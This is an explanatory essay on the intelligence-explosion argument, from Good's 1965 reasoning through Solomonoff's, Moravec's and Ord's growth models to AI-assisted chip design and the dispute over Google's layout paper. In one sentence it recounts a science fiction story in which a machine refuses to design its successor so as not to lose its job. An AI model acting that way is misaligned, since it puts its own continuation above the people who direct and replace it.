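# The intelligence explosion as a feedback loop: AI that designs faster computers, and the dispute over superintelligence

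## Good's argument of 1965 and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the ability of machines, caused by machines designing better machines. A machine with that skill could design a faster or cleverer one, which could design the next one sooner, and so on. People who expect a Singularity (a predicted break in human history, which the best-known writers on it define differently) often base their prediction on this feedback loop, and critics of the prediction often dispute the loop.

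For decades the loop was only theoretical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, opens with the observation that AI laboratories now increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. The general term for this is recursive self-improvement, which means that AI contributes, to any degree, to making its own successors. The term does not imply an explosion. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it both to successions of AI systems whose intelligence explodes and to those whose gains quickly fizzle out.

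### The argument, step by step

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of that paper concerns how a brain, or an artificial neural network, might store memories and meanings. The explosion takes up a few sentences near the beginning, and they come apart into four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
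2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

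Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine designs better than any human, but step 3 requires it to design "even better machines", meaning machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). A better designer than any human can design a machine that is better than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine is no better than the best machine humans can design, so it can design one better than itself.

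All of this depends on someone building the first machine, and Good argued for that separately. He thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He also gave dates, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1962 Good guessed 1978. In 1965 he said an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and by 1970 he expected one around 1994, give or take ten years. Those dates have passed, which counts against Good as a forecaster but doesn't affect the four steps of his argument.

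He had made the same argument earlier, in a lecture at the computer company IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Once people have designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, he said, they can set it to designing an even better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. In this version, the first machine only has to be good enough at design and need not outdo humans at everything. Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

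*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes people teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note to the essay, Good wrote that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He was claiming record speed and did not mention infinity.

### What Good left unsaid

Step 3 yields only one better machine, so an explosion requires the process to repeat. Ord describes this repetition as implicit in the famous passage. Elsewhere in the 1965 paper, Good writes that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", but he asserts this without deriving it. He did consider one way the process might stop, citing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine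 could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, so the loop can run through one growing machine as well as a series of separate ones.

Repetition is also not enough if the gains shrink. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that yields a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that sequence is more intelligent than its designer, but however long the sequence runs, none gets more than about 21% above the starting level. If each round adds 10% instead, fifty rounds multiply the starting level by more than a hundred. Good's steps are compatible with either sequence, but an explosion requires each gain to be large enough to produce another of comparable size.

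The argument also needs the term generation time, the length of a round from one machine to its working successor. If every round doubles ability and takes a year, ability after ten years is 1,024 times what it was. If the first round takes a year but each later round takes twice as long as the one before, because better machines are harder to design or build, only three rounds finish in ten years and ability rises eightfold. Good tacitly assumed that rounds do not lengthen like this. Chalmers treats the timing as needing its own premise, and proposes that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

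But fast hardware shortens only the thinking. A bottleneck is a step in the round, such as fabrication or experiment, that faster or better thinking does not shorten. If a new computer takes six months to design and six months to manufacture and test, a designer a million times faster shortens the round from twelve months to just over six, and even faster designers cannot shorten it to less than six.

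### Kinds of growth

The word "explosion" suggests a curve that bends upwards, but several quite different curves do that. In the table each quantity starts at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4... | Finite-time singularity: 5 ÷ (5 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
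| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, here 100%. In super-exponential growth the percentage itself keeps rising, in the fourth column from 100% in the first year to 200% in the second and 300% in the third. The numbers become enormous, but they are finite at every date.

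The last column is super-exponential too (25%, 33%, 50%, 100%), but its formula reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. For most of the five years this is the slowest column in the table, and at year 4 it has only just caught up with the linear one. It reaches 60 a month before year 5 and about 1,800 a day before. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, as in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of computers that speed up computer design. The laws of physics limit what any real machine can do, so such a model must stop being true by the date of its singularity.

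Generation time determines which of these curves a loop follows. If each round doubles ability, growth is linear when every round takes twice as long as the last, exponential when all rounds take equally long, and reaches a finite-time singularity when every round takes half as long as the last. Ord argues that modellers have neglected generation time, and that singular growth is impossible unless it rapidly approaches zero. If a round can never take less than a week, for example, at most 52 rounds fit into a year, and 52 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement. A loop with such a minimum can still grow super-exponentially.

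Authors use the word "explosion" for different kinds of growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. The NBER paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* counts growth as explosive once it is super-exponential. Good's standard was looser than either, since fast enough exponential growth would meet it. Someone who denies that an explosion can happen may therefore be denying only that capabilities can go to infinity in finite time, which does not contradict Good.

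### Returns to research

Economists use one number, the returns to research, or r, to express whether gains are large enough. It is the number of times output (the ability of the resulting AI) doubles when input (all the research done so far) doubles. Doubling the research therefore multiplies ability by 4 if r is 2, but only by about 1.41 if r is 0.5.

Now close the loop, so that AI does all the research and works faster in proportion to its ability. Each successive doubling of the accumulated research takes twice as much work as the one before, and the AI doing that work has become 2^r times as productive. The time for each doubling is therefore 2 ÷ 2^r times the time for the previous one:

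- With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and growth accelerates.
- With r = 1, each takes equally long, and growth is exponential.
- With r = 0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long, and growth keeps slowing in percentage terms.

If C is the accumulated research and ability is C^r, the loop follows dC/dt = C^r, and C reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. The equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research immediately, so the generation time is effectively zero. If each round instead takes a fixed minimum time, C no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, but it still grows super-exponentially when r is above 1.

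Good never discussed r, but he assumed it was high when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents models in which an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if bottlenecks slow the loop. The NBER economists find that automation can offset these diminishing returns, because progress in one field of research raises productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. A low r for one field on its own therefore does not rule out an explosion.

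### Speed and quality of thought

"Better" in step 3 can mean two things. A machine can run faster than its predecessor, thinking the same thoughts in less time, or it can think better thoughts, noticing what its predecessor overlooked or grasping a concept its predecessor could not.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated the effect of speed alone in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one, half a minute might seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a lifetime. (A year has about 31.5 million seconds.) Such a mind could do a year of engineering in half a minute, but it might also make every mistake a human engineer would have made. If it believes a false theory of how heat moves through a chip, it will produce a year's worth of bad designs in that time.

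The two overlap in practice, because a fast mind has time to check its work and catch some of its mistakes. But some ideas may stay beyond its reach however much time it has. Minsky thought that longer lives would help people learn, but that their brains would eventually reach a limit and need more capacity. Good expected computers to perform single operations about a million times faster than the brain, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a vast number of operations at once, as the brain does.

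A speed explosion is the version of the argument in which each machine runs faster than the last but is no cleverer per step of thought. Chalmers treats it as logically independent of growth in intelligence, and he does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter, since the machine must surpass people at all intellectual activities. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses a separate term, AI+, for a machine that is merely more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An ordinary human mind running a million times faster might well be superintelligent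 by Bostrom's definition, which concerns performance, but not by Chalmers's, under which the added speed would not make it more intelligent.

In Good's argument, superintelligence causes the runaway, since the loop starts only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Chalmers instead starts from a machine only somewhat above the human level, and superintelligence is the result at the end of the chain.

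## Solomonoff and Moravec: computers that speed up the design of the next computer

Good made his argument in words. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave a similar argument equations and a timetable. He was a physicist by training who worked on a mathematical theory of how machines could learn from data, and his paper is only five pages long. In it he divided the progress of AI into seven milestones, the first of them already past:

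- Milestone A: the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, where modern AI research began.
- Milestone B: a general theory of problem solving, covering even what people call creative or insightful.
- Milestone C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- Milestone D: a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it reads in a usable form.
- Milestone E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for, such as mathematics and science.
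- Milestone F: a machine with roughly the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G: a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff was least sure when B would come. He thought it could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely, because few people were working on general theory and industry was drawing graduate students away. After B he expected quick progress: five to ten years to C and D, a few more to E, about ten from E to F, and about eleven from F to G.

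Getting from E to F mainly takes money. Training the first human-level machine would be expensive, but its owners could cheaply copy the contents of its memory into the next machine. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were advancing computer science, so ten thousand copies would come close to matching them. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about 10 million dollars in 1985, and that the price of computing halved about every four years. Hardware for ten thousand copies would therefore have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and about 100 million forty years later.

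Between F and G the research begins to speed itself up. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Solomonoff's model has two rules:

- dc/dt = Rx. The community grows as fast as money can buy machines. R is the yearly spending, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. He set A at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that the human community alone doubles x every four years.

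By the second rule, a community twice as large doubles x every two years, and one eight times as large doubles it every six months. Combining the rules gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, once c is large, doubling the community quadruples the rate at which it grows, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date.

R = 1 means spending enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. By Solomonoff's figures, infinity then comes after 4.62 years. It comes after 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and after 21.51 with R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth delays it by only about 17 years. An exact solution of his equation gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. In his own example, the budget is 10 million dollars a year and ten thousand machines cost 100 million, which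 makes R 0.1 and explains the eleven years from F to G.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the likely weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past falls in cost had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He still expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He suggested that the shock would be like receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and digital computers in a single year.

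This fallback holds up much better than the infinity does. In his equation with R = 0.1, the community has only doubled after five and a half years. It passes one hundred about six weeks before the infinity, when the cost of computing has to be halving every two weeks, which is implausible for anything that people have to manufacture. If the cost can never halve faster than once every six months, the community still reaches one hundred just under twelve years after the start, about a year later than in the original model.

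In an afterword, Solomonoff revised two of his guesses. Hardware equal to a brain might cost 3 to 10 times as much as he had said, but a machine equal to the whole community might be smaller than he had said by at least the same factor, because the parts of one machine can share information far more fully than separate people can. Economists usually assume that human researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. In the growth models that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reviews, doubling the number of researchers therefore less than doubles what they achieve.

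The machines in these equations become cheaper and therefore more numerous, which Chalmers calls a "population explosion" in a footnote. None of them has to think faster than its predecessor. In the better-known version of the argument, the machines become faster instead of cheaper.

### The halving series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published that version in 1996 in a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He began from Moore's law, here meaning the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years, and restated it as a doubling every two *subjective* years of work. A subjective year is a year as the designer experiences it, so a machine that thinks twice as fast as a human gets through two of them in each calendar year. If machines equal to human designers take over the work at year 0, the doublings arrive like this:

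| Doubling | Time it takes | When it is complete | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | year 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | year 3 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | year 3.5 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | year 3.75 | 16 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days before year 4 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before year 4 | about 1 million |

Each doubling takes half of the time left before year 4, so infinitely many doublings fit before then. Their lengths in years, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., add up to 4.

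Chalmers, who quotes the essay, named this the speed explosion and then combined it with growth in intelligence. Suppose that every two subjective years a machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Within four calendar years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. Even a 1% gain in intelligence per generation would be enough, because each generation takes half as long as the last, so there is no limit to how many times the gain can be repeated. Physical limits would stop this short of infinity, but Chalmers thought it unlikely that human thought is anywhere near them.

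The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected to Yudkowsky's argument within the year, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He wrote that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doubling every two subjective years. The second objection is the stronger one against the speed explosion, which makes no claim about smartness. Moore's law describes doublings over calendar years, during which human designers thought at a constant speed. We can't tell from the law alone how much of each two-year period went on thinking and how much on building and testing.

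Engineers have always used existing computers to design new chips, but this history is weak evidence, in either direction, about what happens once the engineer is a computer too. A faster computer doesn't make a human engineer think faster. Yudkowsky discussed this history in a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much more slowly chips would improve if the engineers at Intel, the chip maker, could use only computers from 1998, and answered that progress would not fall back to anything like its 1998 level. He also did not expect computers from 2018 to make the engineers ten times faster.

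By then Yudkowsky had given up the halving series as a forecast. In a message headed *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback that "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue for ever, or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human designers and the same doubling time. He still kept the conclusion, calling the series a "least-case argument" because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed. He estimated that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first machine with more than human scientific ability. For the manufacturing side of that estimate he relied on what he called an "amateur's grasp" of the field, so the one-hour figure has much weaker support than the earlier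 four-year figure.

### The same loop without steps

In the halving series, improvements arrive in large pieces. The designers work at speed 1 for two whole years and then jump to speed 2. Suppose instead that every small gain reaches them the moment they make it. If V is their speed, the loop follows

dV/dt = kV²

In the equation dV/dt = kV², one factor of V comes from steady percentage growth, which is proportional to the current speed, and the other comes from the designers working V times as fast. If speed initially grows at a rate that would double it in two years, k is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347 per year. Starting from V = 1, the solution is V = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite at t = 1/k = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

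The two dates, 4 years and 2.9 years, differ because the designers in the halving series spend each round waiting for an upgrade they have already partly worked out. Without the wait, the first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of 2, and every later doubling is shortened by the same proportion. If the designers upgrade twice per doubling, multiplying their speed by 1.41 each time, their speed becomes infinite after 3.4 years. Ord compares the effect to compound interest, which grows faster when the bank credits it daily rather than yearly.

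### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached the same equation from a different starting point in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The title refers to Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who made the term Singularity popular. Moravec let W stand for the world's knowledge and assumed that each additional unit of it multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor. In convenient units, V = exp(W).

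If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t). That is ordinary exponential growth, the regular Moore's law. If computers create all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V, and the result follows in three steps:

1. Substituting exp(W) for V gives dW/dt = exp(W), which is the same as exp(−W) dW = dt.
2. Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t, if the clock is set so that the constant is zero.
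3. Hence exp(−W) = −t, so W = ln(−1/t) and V = −1/t.

Time t is negative and rises towards zero. Speed V is 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and becomes infinite at t = 0. Since V = exp(W) and dW/dt = V, dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V². Moravec's model is the continuous version of the halving series, in different units.

In the version he thought most realistic, people keep working alongside the machines, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution, V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), looks like the regular Moore's law for a long time. The machines contribute as much as the people when V = 1, at t = −ln 2, and the singularity comes at t = 0. People alone used to double the speed of computers in a time of ln 2, so the singularity comes only one old doubling time after the machines' contribution equals the people's, or two years if speed used to double every two years.

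Moravec called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations that multiply each other's benefits, such as a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and copper wiring. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation.

The assumption that every doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work is a strong one, because it implies that the returns to research, r, rise above 1 and keep rising without limit. Going from two years of accumulated work to four yields one more doubling of speed, going from four to eight yields two, and going from eight to sixteen yields four. The assumption therefore rules out improvements getting harder to find, which is the main objection from critics with data on the chip industry.

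Moravec therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, and was surprised that the singularity was hard to remove. It remained when he replaced V = exp(W) with V = exp(√W), which rises far more slowly, and even with V = W². He justified the square by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. The curve became exponential only at V = W. In terms of r, V = W² is r = 2 and V = W is r = 1, so he had arrived at the threshold that economists now use.

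In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec looked for the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that does not. He considered a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x raised to a power above 1. If the power is (n + 1)/n, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which becomes infinite at t = n. A power of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, a power of 1.1 at t = 10 and a power of 1.01 at t = 100. The singularity comes later as the power approaches 1, but it disappears only when the power reaches 1.

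He then tried a growth rate between x and every such power, dx/dt = x(1 + ln x). The solution is exp(eᵗ − 1), a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. It reaches 5.6 at t = 1, 595 at t = 2 and 194 million at t = 3, but stays finite at all times. Squaring the factor (1 + ln x) brought the singularity back, at t = 1. He could get closer and closer to the boundary without crossing it by adding more logarithms.

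### Kurzweil's preference for growth without a singularity

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has done most to popularise the Singularity, doesn't expect a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he starts with the cautious assumption that computer power is proportional to knowledge (V = W), which gives exponential growth. He then adds the exponential growth of spending on computing, and knowledge follows a double exponential.

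Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found a weakness in this step. The extra money in Kurzweil's equations grows independently of knowledge. If knowledge had any positive effect on the money available for computing, the equations would have a finite-time singularity. The double exponential depends on leaving out a feedback that Kurzweil describes elsewhere in the same appendix, where he attributes economic growth to the growing power of technology.

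Kurzweil's other route to the double exponential avoids this difficulty. He adds to the growth rate a term of the form W ln W, which he explains as a network effect. A network with n users serves n people, and its value to each of them grows only as the logarithm of n, because an internet twice as large is more useful to any one person but not twice as useful. The resulting equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, is Moravec's boundary case. (Kurzweil gives the solution as exp(eᵗ). The exact solution for W = 1 at the start is Moravec's exp(eᵗ − 1), which has the same shape.)

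He preferred this form to the powers above 1 because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy, and because he thought the historical data matched a double exponential. But finite matter and energy will also stop the double exponential, only later, since it passes 10²³ by t = 4 and reaches about 10⁶⁴ by t = 5. If a double exponential can describe the growth of computing for a while and then fail, so can a curve with a singularity.

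The evidence on the second reason leans slightly against him. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) statistically analysed six long-run trends in the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. It rejected plain exponential growth in all six. In most cases, a hyperbola, the simplest curve with a finite-time singularity, fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential. But people produced nearly all of that growth, so even a perfect fit would show little about a loop in which machines do the research.

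### Ord's theorem on generation times

Moravec and Kurzweil argued about how strongly ability feeds back into research. Ord argued in August 2026 that the time this feedback takes matters more.

Ord begins by explaining Moravec's boundary. Suppose a system of ability A improves at the rate f(A). A small gain dA takes time dA ÷ f(A), so the total time to reach infinite ability is the integral of 1/f(A). If f(A) is A², the integral from 1 upwards is exactly 1, so the system reaches infinite ability after one unit of time. If f(A) is A ln A, the integral is infinite, so the system never gets there. Ord thinks growth of the form A ln A could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, but he thinks this would require a narrow range of conditions.

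All this assumes instant feedback. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding A² to ability A, then ability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It stays finite in every year. Under the continuous equation with the same A², ability reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Ability has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

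- The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total. He names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite time into infinitely many steps.
- The gains of all the rounds, added together, exceed every finite amount. He names this the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make ability infinite. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total, however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and ability passes every finite level by then.

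The halving series passes both tests. It passes the first easily, since the machines need not double in speed each time. Moravec had noticed that it is enough for successive generations to run at 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original speed, and so on through the squares. The generation times then add up to 2 × (1 + ¼ + ⅑ + ...) years, or about 3.3. If the speeds rise only as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total is 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ...) years, which grows without limit because the generation times shrink towards zero too slowly. A larger gain per round cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

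The theorem sorts growth by whether it becomes infinite in a finite time (a singularity), not by how fast it is, so growth without a singularity can be the greater concern over the next decade. Ord gives two examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years, and each round multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. There is no singularity, but an ability that starts at 1 exceeds 10⁶⁰⁰ after four rounds, in little more than two years. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to ability. This growth reaches a singularity after about a century, but ten years in, an ability that started at 1 has reached only about 11.

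For the same reason, rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming. Suppose an AI system's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued for a year, ability would multiply about 300 times, but it would remain finite however long the pattern lasted. A modeller who used only power laws would wrongly conclude that the curve was heading for infinity. Shrinking doubling times don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If each round takes a year and ability follows the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, the doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about a month in the fifth, but ability is still finite after any number of years.

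Ord therefore argues that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An r above 1, measured over some range, is limited evidence for a singularity. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training new models.

### The phases Ord expects

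Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are already short. An AI system can rewrite in seconds the software that surrounds it and feeds it its tasks, but such software is a small part of what makes a system good at research, so improving it again and again, with the model itself unchanged, should soon stop paying. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Machines might shorten each of these loops a great deal, yet he expects each to have a minimum. If every round multiplies ability by about the same factor, growth then passes through four phases:

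- Phase 0: people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more and more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: AI does all the research, but the generation time has reached its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate.
- Phase 3: ability approaches some ceiling, and the curve flattens.

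Everything after phase 0 depends on the assumption that each round improves computers by a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential even with a fixed generation time.

Ord's argument refutes the prediction that a quantity like this will become infinite, but hardly anyone makes that prediction. Solomonoff treated his infinity as a sign that the equations had failed, Kurzweil avoided equations that contain one, and Ord says he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects one. Sandberg had already told economists who reject any model with a singularity that such a model can fit present or near-future growth accurately and still stop applying before the infinity. He saw no reason to demand that a simplified model hold for all time. Ord adds a reason to expect the speed explosion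 to fail in a particular way, with the growth rate levelling off while ability is still rising fast.

### A loop with six months of fabrication

A small change to the halving series shows how much of it survives. Suppose that each doubling of speed takes 24 months, as before, but that only 18 of them are design work. The other six go on fabrication, the bottleneck. (The figures are for illustration.) The design time halves with every round:

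| Round | Design (months) | Fabrication (months) | Years since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 6 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 6 | 5.4 | 32 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.0 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 6 | 8.0 | 1,024 |

Ten doublings take about 8 years. They would take 4 years without the fixed step, and 20 with human designers throughout. At year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original series, the machines in this version run at 4 times their starting speed and are a few weeks from finishing the third round. The first five or six rounds correspond to Ord's phase 1. After that, speed doubles about every six months, as in his phase 2. Because no generation takes less than six months, the total time grows without limit, so the Zeno condition fails and there is no singularity.

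The acceleration is still large. After twenty years, human designers would have made computers about a thousand times faster, and the machines would have made them about 17 billion times faster, if nothing else had stopped them by then. The pace of doubling settles at four times the human pace because fabrication takes up a quarter of the original round. If fabrication took half, the pace could reach at most twice the human pace, and ten doublings would take 12 years. How much a speed explosion would accelerate progress therefore depends on the share of the round that faster thinking cannot shorten.

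That share may not stay fixed, because machine designers could also work on faster ways to fabricate chips. If they cut the whole round to a week, speed would still never become infinite, but it would rise more than 10¹⁵-fold every year. Ord makes a similar point about danger, noting that an AI industry moving only ten times as fast as before, on a curve of the same shape, would still fit a decade of progress into every year.

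The designers could also use the waiting time. In the tenth round they think 512 times as fast as people do, so six months of fabrication gives them 256 subjective years. If they can work out several further improvements in that time, before the next chip goes to the factory, each round will bring much more than a doubling, and growth can stay super-exponential despite the six-month delay. If they need measurements from each finished chip before they can improve on it, they will spend most of those 256 years waiting.

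## AI in chip design since 2020

The feedback loop exists in hardware only if AI makes chip design faster or better and the resulting chips then speed up the design of their successors. Since 2020 several companies have published evidence of the first effect. Evidence of the second is much harder to find, partly because a chip takes years to get from an idea to a data centre, and AI has shortened only some of the steps.

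### The stages of making a chip

- Architecture: engineers decide what the chip is for, which operations it carries out in hardware and where its memory sits. AI can work out alternatives, but people choose among them. Cognichip, a maker of AI design software, describes its product in these terms in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.
- Logic code: engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, at a level of detail known as RTL (register-transfer level). AI now writes and rewrites a good deal of this code.
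- Verification: engineers simulate the code and test whether it does what the architecture requires. This often takes more than half of the total budget, as Krishna, Krishna and Chin note in *Design Conductor* (2026), because one factory run can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody wants to find a bug afterwards. AI writes tests and traces failures. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* that his team launches "hundreds" of AI agents for verification and for fixing the speed and size of circuits.
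- Layout: software turns the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires. Machine learning was in commercial layout tools by the early 2020s. In *ASIC-Agent* (2025), a research system, one AI agent handles verification and another handles layout. When the layout is finished, the team sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.
- Fabrication: the factory prints the layout on silicon, which takes months. None of the companies discussed below claims that AI shortened this stage.
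- Testing: engineers power up the first chips, look for faults and write the software that makes the chips useful. AI now writes much of that software.
- Deployment: the factory raises its output, and data centres install the chips as fast as their supply of electric power allows.

People still decide which chip to build, what counts as a good result and when the design is ready for the factory.

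### Google's layout method and the dispute over it

The best-known early claim, about chip layout, appeared in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, all then at Google. Their system places a chip's large blocks, such as memories, one at a time on an empty grid. Ordinary software then fits the small logic cells around them, and the system receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. It learns by trial and error to raise this score, training on older chip designs before working on a new one. According to the paper, it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those engineers had spent months on. Google had used it for the next generation of the TPU, its own AI chip. The paper also predicted a feedback loop in which AI-designed hardware would fuel advances in AI.

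Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because the chip designs belonged to Google. In 2022 Google released part of the code. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and tested the method on public designs. A commercial tool usually did better, as did simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s that tries random moves and mostly keeps the ones that help. The team also found that the released code relied on starting positions from a commercial layout tool, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Igor Markov (2023), a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, argued in *The False Dawn* that the *Nature* paper withheld the data needed to judge it and that existing tools gave better layouts in less time.

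In Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean (2024) objected that the San Diego group had not pre-trained the method on older designs, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested it on designs from outdated manufacturing processes. The lack of pre-training is a serious fault in the test, because the method's main claimed advantage is that it learns from experience. But Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024, after the criticism. *Nature* reviewed the complaints and let the original paper stand, with an addendum.

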